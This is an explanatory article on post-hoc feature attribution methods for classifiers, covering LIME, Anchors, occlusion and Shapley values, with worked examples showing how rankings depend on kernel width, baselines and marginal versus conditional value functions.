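# Post-hoc feature attribution for text and tabular classifiers, and how far the methods agree

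## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to the output. The number usually has a sign, which shows whether that part raised or lowered the output. A lender can use attributions to find the reasons for a refusal, a chemist can see which parts of a molecule led a model to flag it as toxic, and an engineer can catch a model that has learned the wrong thing. Dozens of methods compute attributions, and they often give different numbers for the same model and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, traces many of these differences to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

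A classifier is a trained model that maps an input to a score or a probability for each class. A tabular classifier might take a loan applicant's income, debt and years at the current address and return the probability of default. A text classifier might take a news article and return a probability for each of the topics sport, politics and business. A feature attribution assigns a number to each feature, or unit of the input. The features are columns of the table in the loan example, and words or tokens in the news example. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit. An attribution for a particular applicant could be +0.11 for debt, −0.04 for income and +0.02 for years at the address, where a positive number means that the feature raises the predicted probability of default. An explainer is any procedure that produces such a list.

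The features in an explanation can differ from the quantities the classifier computes with. Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a long row of numbers that a reader can't interpret. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead assigns its scores to the presence or absence of whole words.

An attribution explains a model's score, not the decision based on that score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that a lender may grant credit to somebody with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. Even a perfect explanation of the default probability would not explain why the lender approved the loan.

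### Why people want a number per feature

Accuracy on test data can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. The attribution for one post showed that the prediction relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the message headers didn't fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class to predict. An attribution that lists "patient ID" near the top makes this problem very easy to spot, though it is very hard to find in the raw data.

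In drug discovery, feature attributions can help chemists decide how to modify a promising compound. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) found in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that their attributions matched what chemists already knew about the groups of atoms that make a compound toxic.

In the United States, a creditor who turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that duty, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Reducing a full list of attributions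 to four reasons requires a selection rule, a procedure that chooses features, reasons, examples or even whole models by their attributions.

Many financial firms use these tools. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms already used AI. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, 81% of the respondents who used AI also used some explainability method. The two most popular were feature importance, which gives a general ranking of features, and Shapley values, which assess each feature's impact by considering combinations of features.

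### Local and global, post hoc and readable

A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a local one concerns a single prediction. The two can differ a great deal. Baehrens and colleagues give an example with points on a plane, where the positive class fills a right-angled triangle. A global method correctly finds the two coordinates equally important. But along one of the short sides the class depends almost entirely on one coordinate, along the other short side it depends on the other, and both matter only on the hypotenuse and at the corners.

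Baehrens and colleagues' second example uses the Iris data, with a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The explanation for *Iris setosa* is that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for *Iris virginica* that they are larger. Averaging the signed effects over both species partly cancels them, so a feature that matters to nearly every flower could look unimportant overall. They give such cancellation as a reason for examining predictions individually.

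Some models hardly need an explainer. One can read a decision tree's rule by following the path from root to leaf. Taking logarithms turns naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, into a sum of separate contributions from the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, apply it to a Titanic passenger. The starting chance of survival is 32%, and the model predicts 67%. Only being female raises the chance, while travelling third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly.

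Post hoc methods, by contrast, are applied after training and leave the classifier unchanged. Part of their appeal is that a general method works with different types of model. If a hospital replaces its model with a better one of another type, staff can keep using the same explanation method instead of learning a new one. They can also compare how the two models treat the same patient. However, a fully general method can only change the inputs and observe the output. Since there is no readable structure to check an attribution against, one has to ask how faithful it is, meaning how well it reflects what the classifier uses.

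### The linear case

For one kind of model there is a natural answer. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

f(x) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bn·xn

It is tempting to read importance straight off the weights, but a weight depends on the units. Record income in cents and not in euros, and its weight shrinks a hundredfold while every prediction stays the same. Multiplying the weight by the feature's value removes that problem and leaves another, because the product measures distance from zero. Molnar, in *Do Linear Models Create Good Explanations?*, notes that an input with zero in every numerical column is usually an artificial case, unlikely to occur in the data (an applicant aged zero, say). Measuring from the average repairs this:

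contribution of feature i = bi·(xi − average of xi)

The average serves here as the baseline, the reference input, or set of inputs, that stands for "feature absent". When the contributions are added up, b0 cancels and the sum equals f(x) minus the average prediction. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of an apartment with a predicted price of €300,000, where the average is €310,000. A nearby park could add €30,000, the floor area €10,000 and the second-floor location nothing, while a ban on cats could take off €50,000. These contributions sum to −€10,000, the difference between the predicted price and the average.

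Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, work through an even smaller case, f = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, where both features range evenly between −1 and 1 and so average 0. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3, the contributions are 2·(1/2) = 1 and −3·(1/3) = −1. These cancel, so the prediction equals the average prediction of 4, even though both features matter. Such effects are not obvious from a formula, and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, proposed a plot that shows which terms have the largest effect on a given case.

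American lending rules contain much the same calculation. One method that the CFPB accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The commentary permits two averages, one over all applicants and one over those whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark. In an invented example, an applicant gets 20 points for income and 12 for length of residence. All applicants average 35 and 22, so the shortfalls are 15 and 10, and income comes first. Those near the passing mark average 26 and 21, so the shortfalls are 6 and 9, and length of residence comes first. The order of the reasons can therefore depend on the baseline even in this easy case, although little is left to dispute once the baseline is fixed.

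### Where interactions come in

This agreement depends on the model being a sum of separate feature effects. Each feature then contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others, so the order in which the features are examined doesn't matter. An interaction is the part of the output that depends on two or more features jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

Logical OR is about the smallest example. The output is 0 if x1 and x2 are both 0, and 1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/4 to explain. Changing x1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, because x2 is enough by itself, so x1 seems to have contributed nothing. The same is true of x2, so both features get an attribution of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who use this example in both papers, rightly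 call this an incorrect explanation.

The contributions change if the calculation starts with neither feature known. The expected output is then 3/4. Learning that x1 is 1 raises it to 1, so x1 gets the full increase of 1/4 and x2 gets nothing. If x2 is learned first, x2 gets the 1/4 and x1 gets nothing. If each feature is credited with what it would add if it came first, both get 1/4, and the contributions sum to 1/2, twice the actual increase. Each of these calculations needs a value function, a rule that gives the classifier's output when only some of the features are known. The rule here was to average over the unknown features, but other rules are possible. For a linear model with a fixed baseline, all of these procedures would give the same contributions.

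### Origins and families

When Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote their 2010 paper, they knew of only two other general methods for explaining single predictions, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and one by Lemaire and colleagues. Both methods dated from 2008 and varied one feature at a time, so they fail on the OR example. Baehrens and colleagues had meanwhile proposed the gradient, the slope of the class probability with respect to each feature. To solve the problem with varying one feature at a time, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in 2010 and again in 2014, looked at all subsets of features and divided the credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. For text, Martens and Provost developed a method, described in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017), that finds the words one would have to remove from a document to change its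 label. LIME followed in 2016, and late that year *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) linked it to Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, which built on that link, came out in 2017, as did Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates the wide adoption of Shapley values in machine learning to Lundberg and Lee's paper and its accompanying software library.

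The methods now in use fall into a handful of families:

- Local surrogate methods, such as LIME, fit a simpler model (the surrogate) to the classifier's outputs near one input and read the attribution off it.
- Removal methods take features away, singly or in groups, and record how the output changes; Shapley values belong here.
- Gradient methods use the slope of the output, either at the input itself or along a path, as Integrated Gradients does.
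- Propagation methods pass the output score backwards through the layers of a neural network until it reaches the features.
- Attention methods take the weights with which a language model combines information from different tokens.
- Trained explainers learn from many inputs at once, either to imitate the whole classifier or to produce attributions for new inputs directly.

For the families of methods that fit a surrogate model to imitate the classifier, we can measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. Checking the attribution itself is harder. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, observes that people typically choose SHAP, Integrated Gradients or LIME by convention, because real data come without a true attribution to compare against. We can still compute agreement, which is how similar two attributions for the same prediction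 are by a stated measure. Agreement is a weaker property than faithfulness, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### A function with three features

Take a score that depends on three features:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1²·x2 + 2·x3

At the input (1, 3, 0.9), f is 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. At the baseline (0, 0, 0), f is 0, so an attribution that divides the whole difference among the features has scores that sum to 4.8.

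Which of the three features matters most depends on how attribution is defined. The third feature looks easy to credit because it has its own term, and the linear rule gives it 2·0.9 = 1.8. The remaining 3 comes from x1 and x2 together, and all of it disappears if either is zero. If the 3 is split evenly, x1 and x2 each get 1.5 and x3 ranks first. If either of them gets more than 1.8, that feature ranks first instead. Another option is to leave the score undivided and rank the features by how much a small change in each one's current value changes the score.

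## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a linear surrogate, so each feature gets a single coefficient, and these coefficients determine how the features rank. The assumption is that even a complicated classifier behaves fairly simply in a small enough neighbourhood. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

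### From perturbed copies to coefficients

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make several thousand perturbed copies of the input, each of which keeps some features and loses or changes the others. For each copy z, a row of ones and zeros z′, called a mask, records which features stayed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy to get its output f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from the original input x.
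4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the outputs from the masks, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting most.
5. Report the coefficients of g.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the weight and the quantity to minimise as

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies, and D measures distance. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, which for text means limiting the explanation to K words. Finding the best K words exactly is too slow, so LIME first picks K features with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by weighted least squares.

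Explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, uses the same regression with different weights.

### Deleted words and binned columns

With text, removing a feature means deleting a word. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure. For a document with d distinct words, LIME picks a number s between 1 and d at random, then picks s words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. The average copy therefore lacks about half the vocabulary of the original. The distance is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a row of ones, which depends only on the share of words deleted:

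D = 1 − √(1 − s/d), with weight exp(−D² / 2ν²)

Here ν is again the kernel width (σ² = 2ν²), and its default is 0.25. By this formula, a copy with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50, compared with 1 for the original, so the fit is only loosely local.

A table has no equivalent of deletion, since an applicant can't have no age. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does instead. It cuts each numerical column at the quartiles of the training data, which makes four bins. For every copy and every column it picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value from a bell curve truncated at the edges of that bin. The mask has a 1 where the copy landed in the same bin as the original. An explanation therefore refers to a range, such as "income between 20,000 and 35,000". If k columns landed in a different bin, the copy's weight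 is

exp(−k / 2ν²)

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default ν as √(0.75d) for d columns, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75·√d. The neighbourhood is wide under both formulas, since a copy that shares no bin with the original still has a weight of 0.51 under the first and 0.41 under the second.

Because of the binning, two applicants who fall in the same bin on every column get the same attribution, apart from sampling noise, even if the classifier scores them differently. A tiny change that moves an applicant across a bin edge can also alter the attribution a lot.

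LIME also samples each column independently, which produces unrealistic records when columns are related. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this kind of sampling on two measurements of breast tumours, mean radius and mean perimeter, whose correlation is about 0.998. Adding independent noise to the two measurements put 66% of the altered copies in regions with hardly any real data, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. LIME still uses the classifier's outputs on such records to fit its simple model.

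### The three-feature function

The function from the previous section, f = x1²·x2 + 2·x3 at the input (1, 3, 0.9), has only three features, so the fit can include all eight possible masks without sampling. Removing a feature means setting it to its baseline of 0. Each removed feature multiplies a mask's weight by r, a number between 0 and 1.

| Features kept | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 4.8 | 1 |
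| x1, x2 | 3 | r |
| x1, x3 | 1.8 | r |
| x2, x3 | 1.8 | r |
| x1 | 0 | r² |
| x2 | 0 | r² |
| x3 | 1.8 | r² |
| none | 0 | r³ |

The scores follow 3·z1·z2 + 1.8·z3, where each z is 1 if the feature stays and 0 if it goes. Keeping x3 always adds 1.8, so its coefficient is 1.8 whatever the weights. Keeping x1 adds 3 if x2 is also there and nothing otherwise, so its coefficient depends on how much of the total weight lies on masks that keep x2. That share is p = 1/(1+r). The coefficient of x1 is therefore 3p, and by symmetry so is that of x2. The full surrogate is

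g = −3p² + 3p·z1 + 3p·z2 + 1.8·z3

If r is 1, all masks count equally and p is 0.5. The coefficients of x1, x2 and x3 are then 1.5, 1.5 and 1.8, so x3 ranks first. If r is 0.5, p is 2/3 and the coefficients are 2, 2 and 1.8, so x3 ranks last. The order switches when r is 2/3 and p is 0.6.

LIME's weights for tables have exactly this form, with r = exp(−1/2ν²). For three columns, the default width is 1.5 by Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, which gives coefficients of about 1.67, 1.67 and 1.8, so x3 ranks first. It also ranks first under the 0.75·√d version of the default, which gives a width of about 1.3. At a width of 1, the coefficients are 1.87, 1.87 and 1.8, and x3 ranks last. The LIME software samples from four bins per column, so the ranking would change at a different width, but for the same reason.

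It's hard to call either ranking wrong. A narrow neighbourhood measures what x1 adds when nearly all the other features are present, and a wide one measures what it adds when they are often missing. These amounts differ because x1 and x2 interact, so which feature ranks first depends on the neighbourhood's width, a setting few users change.

The coefficients also need not add up to any particular value. Here they sum to 6p + 1.8, which equals the score of 4.8 only when r is 1.

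### What LIME recovers, and what it can lose

With enough copies, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend on the classifier, the input and LIME's settings. For simple classifiers, one can calculate these values exactly and check whether they make sense.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, began with a simplified LIME for tables that weights copies by their distance from the input instead of counting bins. When the classifier is linear, each feature's coefficient is proportional to its slope, and features the classifier doesn't use get zero. However, the multiplier differs between features and depends on the kernel width. They tested 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight other columns that the function ignored. At a width of 1, x1's coefficient was about 11.4 and x2's about −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, x2 disappeared from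 the explanation while x1 stayed.

The default software doesn't have this particular fault. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* the same two researchers showed that for a linear classifier the coefficient of feature j is

weight of j × (mean of j in the input's bin − average of its means in the other bins)

This closely resembles the linear rule of the previous section, weight times distance from the average, and it no longer depends on the kernel width. But the number of bins can now distort the explanation. When an input lies in the middle bin, the mean of that bin may equal the average of the others, which makes the coefficient zero however large the weight. With ten columns of values spread evenly between −10 and 10, four bins gave a sensible explanation, while five bins put every coefficient close to zero.

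The width matters again for other kinds of classifier. On a model of wine quality, the coefficient of one column changed sign as the width varied. Garreau and von Luxburg found a further problem with a decision tree trained on a function of two columns that is flat except for one raised patch. Inputs far from the patch, where nothing changes locally, still got a large coefficient for the first column if their value in that column fell in the same bin as the patch. This happens because counting bins treats such inputs as close to the patch. The effect should fade with more columns, since chance alignments become rarer.

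The results for text are more reassuring. Mardaoui and Garreau examined a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave large positive coefficients to those three words and nearly zero to the rest. The largest was for "food", which the tree checks first. They also examined linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. For these classifiers, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF. They derived this for a very wide neighbourhood, but it also matched their experiments at the default width.

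Even so, in one of their examples the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, close to the default of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that tuning it is especially hard when there are many features.

### Instability and its repairs

All these results hold in the limit of very many copies. A real run uses a few thousand, and a review with 35 distinct words has about 34 billion possible sets of deletions. Each run draws a different tiny sample of them, so two runs on the same input can return different coefficients and sometimes rank the features differently. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get less weight. Later work is less optimistic, starting with *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), which argued that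 users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate.

Drawing more copies is the obvious way to reduce the noise, and it works when the neighbourhood is wide and there are few features. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is enough to guarantee a stated accuracy when every mask is equally likely. That number grows by a factor of more than 16 with each added feature, and halving the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer copies are usually enough. Still, narrowing the neighbourhood to get a more local explanation makes the explanation noisier, because most copies then have weights near zero and contribute almost nothing.

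It makes more sense to draw mostly copies that will have a large weight in the fit. In the three-feature example, keeping every feature with probability p and counting all copies equally gives the same fit as weighting each removal by r, and wastes far fewer queries. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants that improve the sampling. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, samples from a ball around the input and also replaces the linear surrogate with a flexible curve. Its errors were lower and less variable than LIME's on every dataset and classifier in the comparison.

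Another approach keeps the sampling but uses a Bayesian regression, which returns a distribution for each coefficient instead of a single number. The user sees an interval and can draw more copies until it is narrow enough. This is useful when two features have similar coefficients and the user wants to know whether another run would rank them in the same order.

Such an interval reflects only sampling noise. The three-feature example used all eight masks, so it had no sampling noise and its intervals would shrink to points at either kernel width. Yet x3 would still rank first at one width and last at the other. Testing how stable a ranking is therefore requires varying the kernel width as well as the random seed.

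### Anchors

Anchors, published two years after LIME by the same researchers, also works from perturbed copies but returns an if-then rule, called an anchor. When the rule's conditions hold, the predicted label nearly always stays the same, even if other features change. Among sufficiently reliable rules, the method looks for one that applies to the most inputs.

Suppose the label is positive when the three-feature score is 2.5 or above. Keeping x1 and x2 guarantees a score of at least 3, so "x1 = 1 and x2 = 3" is an anchor. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, keeping x3 alone is enough, because it guarantees a score of at least 1.8. The search then selects "x3 = 0.9" over the rule with x1 and x2, because it applies to half of the eight masks rather than a quarter.

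Rules work well for interactions because a rule can include both x1 and x2 without dividing the 3 between them. However, a rule does not give each feature a score, and it depends on the decision threshold and on how the method perturbs the input.

### Why a good fit is not enough

One can measure the quality of LIME's surrogate by its fidelity on the perturbed copies, usually computed as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A high R² does not necessarily validate the coefficients, though *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) takes it to mean that they represent the model's local behaviour well.

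In the three-feature example, the surrogate's weighted R² is 0.80 at a width of 1.5 and 0.83 at a width of 1. Both values are respectable, but nobody could tell from them that x3 drops from first place to last between the two widths. Choosing the width with the higher R² wouldn't help much, since R² climbs towards 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks to the input. The coefficients then approach 3, 3 and 1.8, which add up to 7.8, although the score is 4.8.

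Burger found the same thing on real data, explaining 250 predictions of a random forest trained on six columns of the Adult census dataset. Burger fitted LIME's surrogate first to real records resampled from near each input, then to the same records with columns shuffled, so that each column kept its values but lost its relation to the others. The average squared error on nearby records not used in the fit stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only redrew the records.

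LIME's own sampling did worse on both counts, with an error of 0.017 and a different top feature in 90% of cases. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of its copies as unusual, against 10% of real held-out records. LIME's sampler differs from the resampling in several ways, so this comparison can't show which difference made the results worse.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives another example from the same dataset. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equal-width bins before passing it to an unchanged random forest. LIME's attribution for age changed about three times as much as it would from rerunning LIME alone, while the median R² went from 0.545 to 0.544.

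An average over the neighbourhood can also hide a poor fit close to the input being explained. In a separate experiment, Burger fitted surrogates around 50 points on the decision boundary of a small neural network. The squared error was 0.109 close to the points but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because only 4% of the test copies fell that close. In the three-feature example, the surrogate with a width of 1.5 gives about 4.2 instead of 4.8 at the input it explains.

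A low R² is still informative, because coefficients from a surrogate that fits the classifier poorly are a poor guide to its behavior. The usual response is a more flexible surrogate, such as HF-LIME's curves or the trees in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). For the three-feature function, adding one term for the product of z1 and z2 would be enough. The surrogate becomes 3·z1·z2 + 1.8·z3, which matches all eight scores exactly at any width. But the 3 now belongs to x1 and x2 jointly, and the perfect fit doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

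## Removing features and sharing the credit

### One feature at a time

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is occlusion, which removes the feature and records how far the score falls. In the three-feature example, the score at (1, 3, 0.9) is 4.8, and removing a feature again means setting it to 0. Removing either x1 or x2 lowers the score by 3, and removing x3 lowers it by 1.8. The attribution is therefore (3, 3, 1.8), which LIME's coefficients also approached as the neighbourhood shrank.

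These drops sum to 7.8 instead of 4.8 because the 3 that x1 and x2 produce together counts once for each of them. With logical OR, the sum is too low because both features get zero. Occlusion therefore doesn't divide the score among the features, but it correctly measures how the score changes when one feature alone is removed, and it needs only one extra run of the classifier per feature.

### The Shapley value

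In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Here the features take the place of the people, and the value function v(S) gives the classifier's output when only the features in the set S are known. Start with nothing known, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes on arrival. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n features,

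φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Three features can be added in six orders. x1 adds 3 if x2 is already present and 0 otherwise. x2 comes before x1 in half of the orders, so x1 gets 1.5, and by the same reasoning so does x2. x3 adds 1.8 in every order. The attribution is (1.5, 1.5, 1.8), which sums to 4.8 and ranks x3 first, whereas occlusion ranked it last. In the OR example, each feature gets 1/8, and together they account for the 1/4 to be explained.

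No other way of dividing the credit has all four of these properties, which the literature calls axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the full output minus the output with nothing known.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

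*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, stressed a related property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features are, the feature's score must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed that an older method for trees lacks this property. In its example, a model gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, with an average of 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average score, which gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second model adds 10 points for a cough. Its tree splits on cough first, and the older method's score for cough falls from 40 to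 25, while the Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

Additivity is the axiom with the weakest intuitive support. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have described it as a mathematical convenience. In their example, a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, and every feature gets the same score even if one value is far larger than the rest.

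### What stands for an absent feature

The axioms determine a unique attribution only for a given value function. Suppose the classifier and input in the three-feature example stay the same, but the baseline is (1, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0). The baseline score is still 0, so there is still 4.8 to divide. But x1 already has its value of 1 in the baseline, so adding it never changes the score. Adding x2 now raises the score by 3 in every order, and the attribution is (0, 3, 1.8).

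This dependence on the baseline can be useful. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider an applicant who was refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero attribution, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

Often no single baseline is natural, so the usual solution is to average over many records. The marginal version keeps the known values and fills in the rest from records drawn at random from the whole dataset. The conditional version draws only from records that match the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

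*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple case where they differ. Two columns, x1 and x2, always hold the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The classifier returns x1 and does not use x2. For the record (1, 1), the output is 1, while the average output over all records is 1/2.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
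|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x2 never adds anything, so x1 gets the full 1/2 and x2 gets zero. In the conditional version, knowing that x2 is 1 also reveals that x1 is 1, so whichever column comes first gets the 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives each column 1/4.

### The dispute over dependent features

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right. They reason that a classifier's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, and that the way to find the effect of a cause is to set its value without changing anything else. They were responding to a mismatch in SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee had defined with conditional values but approximated with marginal ones because conditional values are hard to compute. In their view, the approximation was better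 than the definition, so researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional values were making it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to crediting unused features. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, and the conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven. The conditional version also behaves strangely when data are sparse. If every value in a record is unique in the dataset, any one of them identifies the record, so all features get equal scores whatever the classifier does. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline.

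They also object to averaging in general, because it can give the two features of the function x1 + x2 different scores at (2, 2), even though both play the same role in the function. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct, because the feature whose value is further from its average moves the output further from the average output. The linear rule in the first section also scores features this way.

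The main objection to marginal values is that computing them, like LIME's sampling, requires running the classifier on impossible records. In Kumar and colleagues' example, one column is the product of two others, and filling it in at random breaks that relation. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that discriminated on real records but behaved differently on artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

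Kumar and colleagues don't accept the conditional version either, because its scores depend on which columns count as features. Suppose a classifier multiplies two independent columns that both average zero. Each column gets half of the credit. If an exact copy of the second column is added to the table, their formulas give two thirds of the credit to the first column and a sixth to each of the two identical columns, although the predictions are the same. Two fairness audits of the same classifier could therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature.

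*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. The paper tests a loan model by replacing each applicant's features with their average values one by one, starting with the top-ranked feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were replaced in the order of the marginal ranking. This is not strong evidence, because the model was linear, and in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change that this replacement causes.

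Chen and colleagues' experiment on genes is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores spread credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores. But marginal scores also improved when they switched to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes.

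The disagreement over marginal and conditional Shapley values persists. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard. If the aim is to find out which features a classifier uses, the case for marginal values is stronger, because they are always zero for a feature the classifier doesn't use. Conditional values show how much knowing a feature tells us about the prediction, which matters if the classifier may be using a proxy for a feature it isn't supposed to use.

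### Computing the scores

The number of feature sets doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids running them all. It uses LIME's regression, but a mask that keeps s of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of masks that keep s features. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier there and makes the scores sum correctly. LIME's weights fall steadily as features disappear. KernelSHAP's are highest for masks that keep one feature or all but one, and with 15 features such a mask counts 1,716 times as much as one that keeps seven.

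With three features, the six masks between the empty and full ones all have the same weight, and the regression returns (1.5, 1.5, 1.8). The surrogate fits badly, with an output 1.5 too high on four of those six masks. But its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, so the poor fit here doesn't mean they are wrong.

With more features, KernelSHAP has to sample masks, which brings back sampling noise. A popular remedy is to run each sampled mask together with its opposite, which keeps exactly the features that the mask drops. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works so well because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the outputs for a mask and its opposite. In the example, the surrogate is 1.5 too high both for x1 alone and for x2 and x3 together, so the errors cancel. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP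 with paired masks gives the same estimates as a regression that includes every product of two features.

Fumagalli and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which fits only this difference and adds the most important higher-order interactions. They compared it with ten other estimators at roughly 100 classifier runs per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for four of them on a language model and two tabular datasets. Errors are comparable only within a column.

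| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 features | NHANES, 79 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over random orderings of the features. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that more often samples the masks with the most influence on the regression. RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs and then corrects for the trees' errors.

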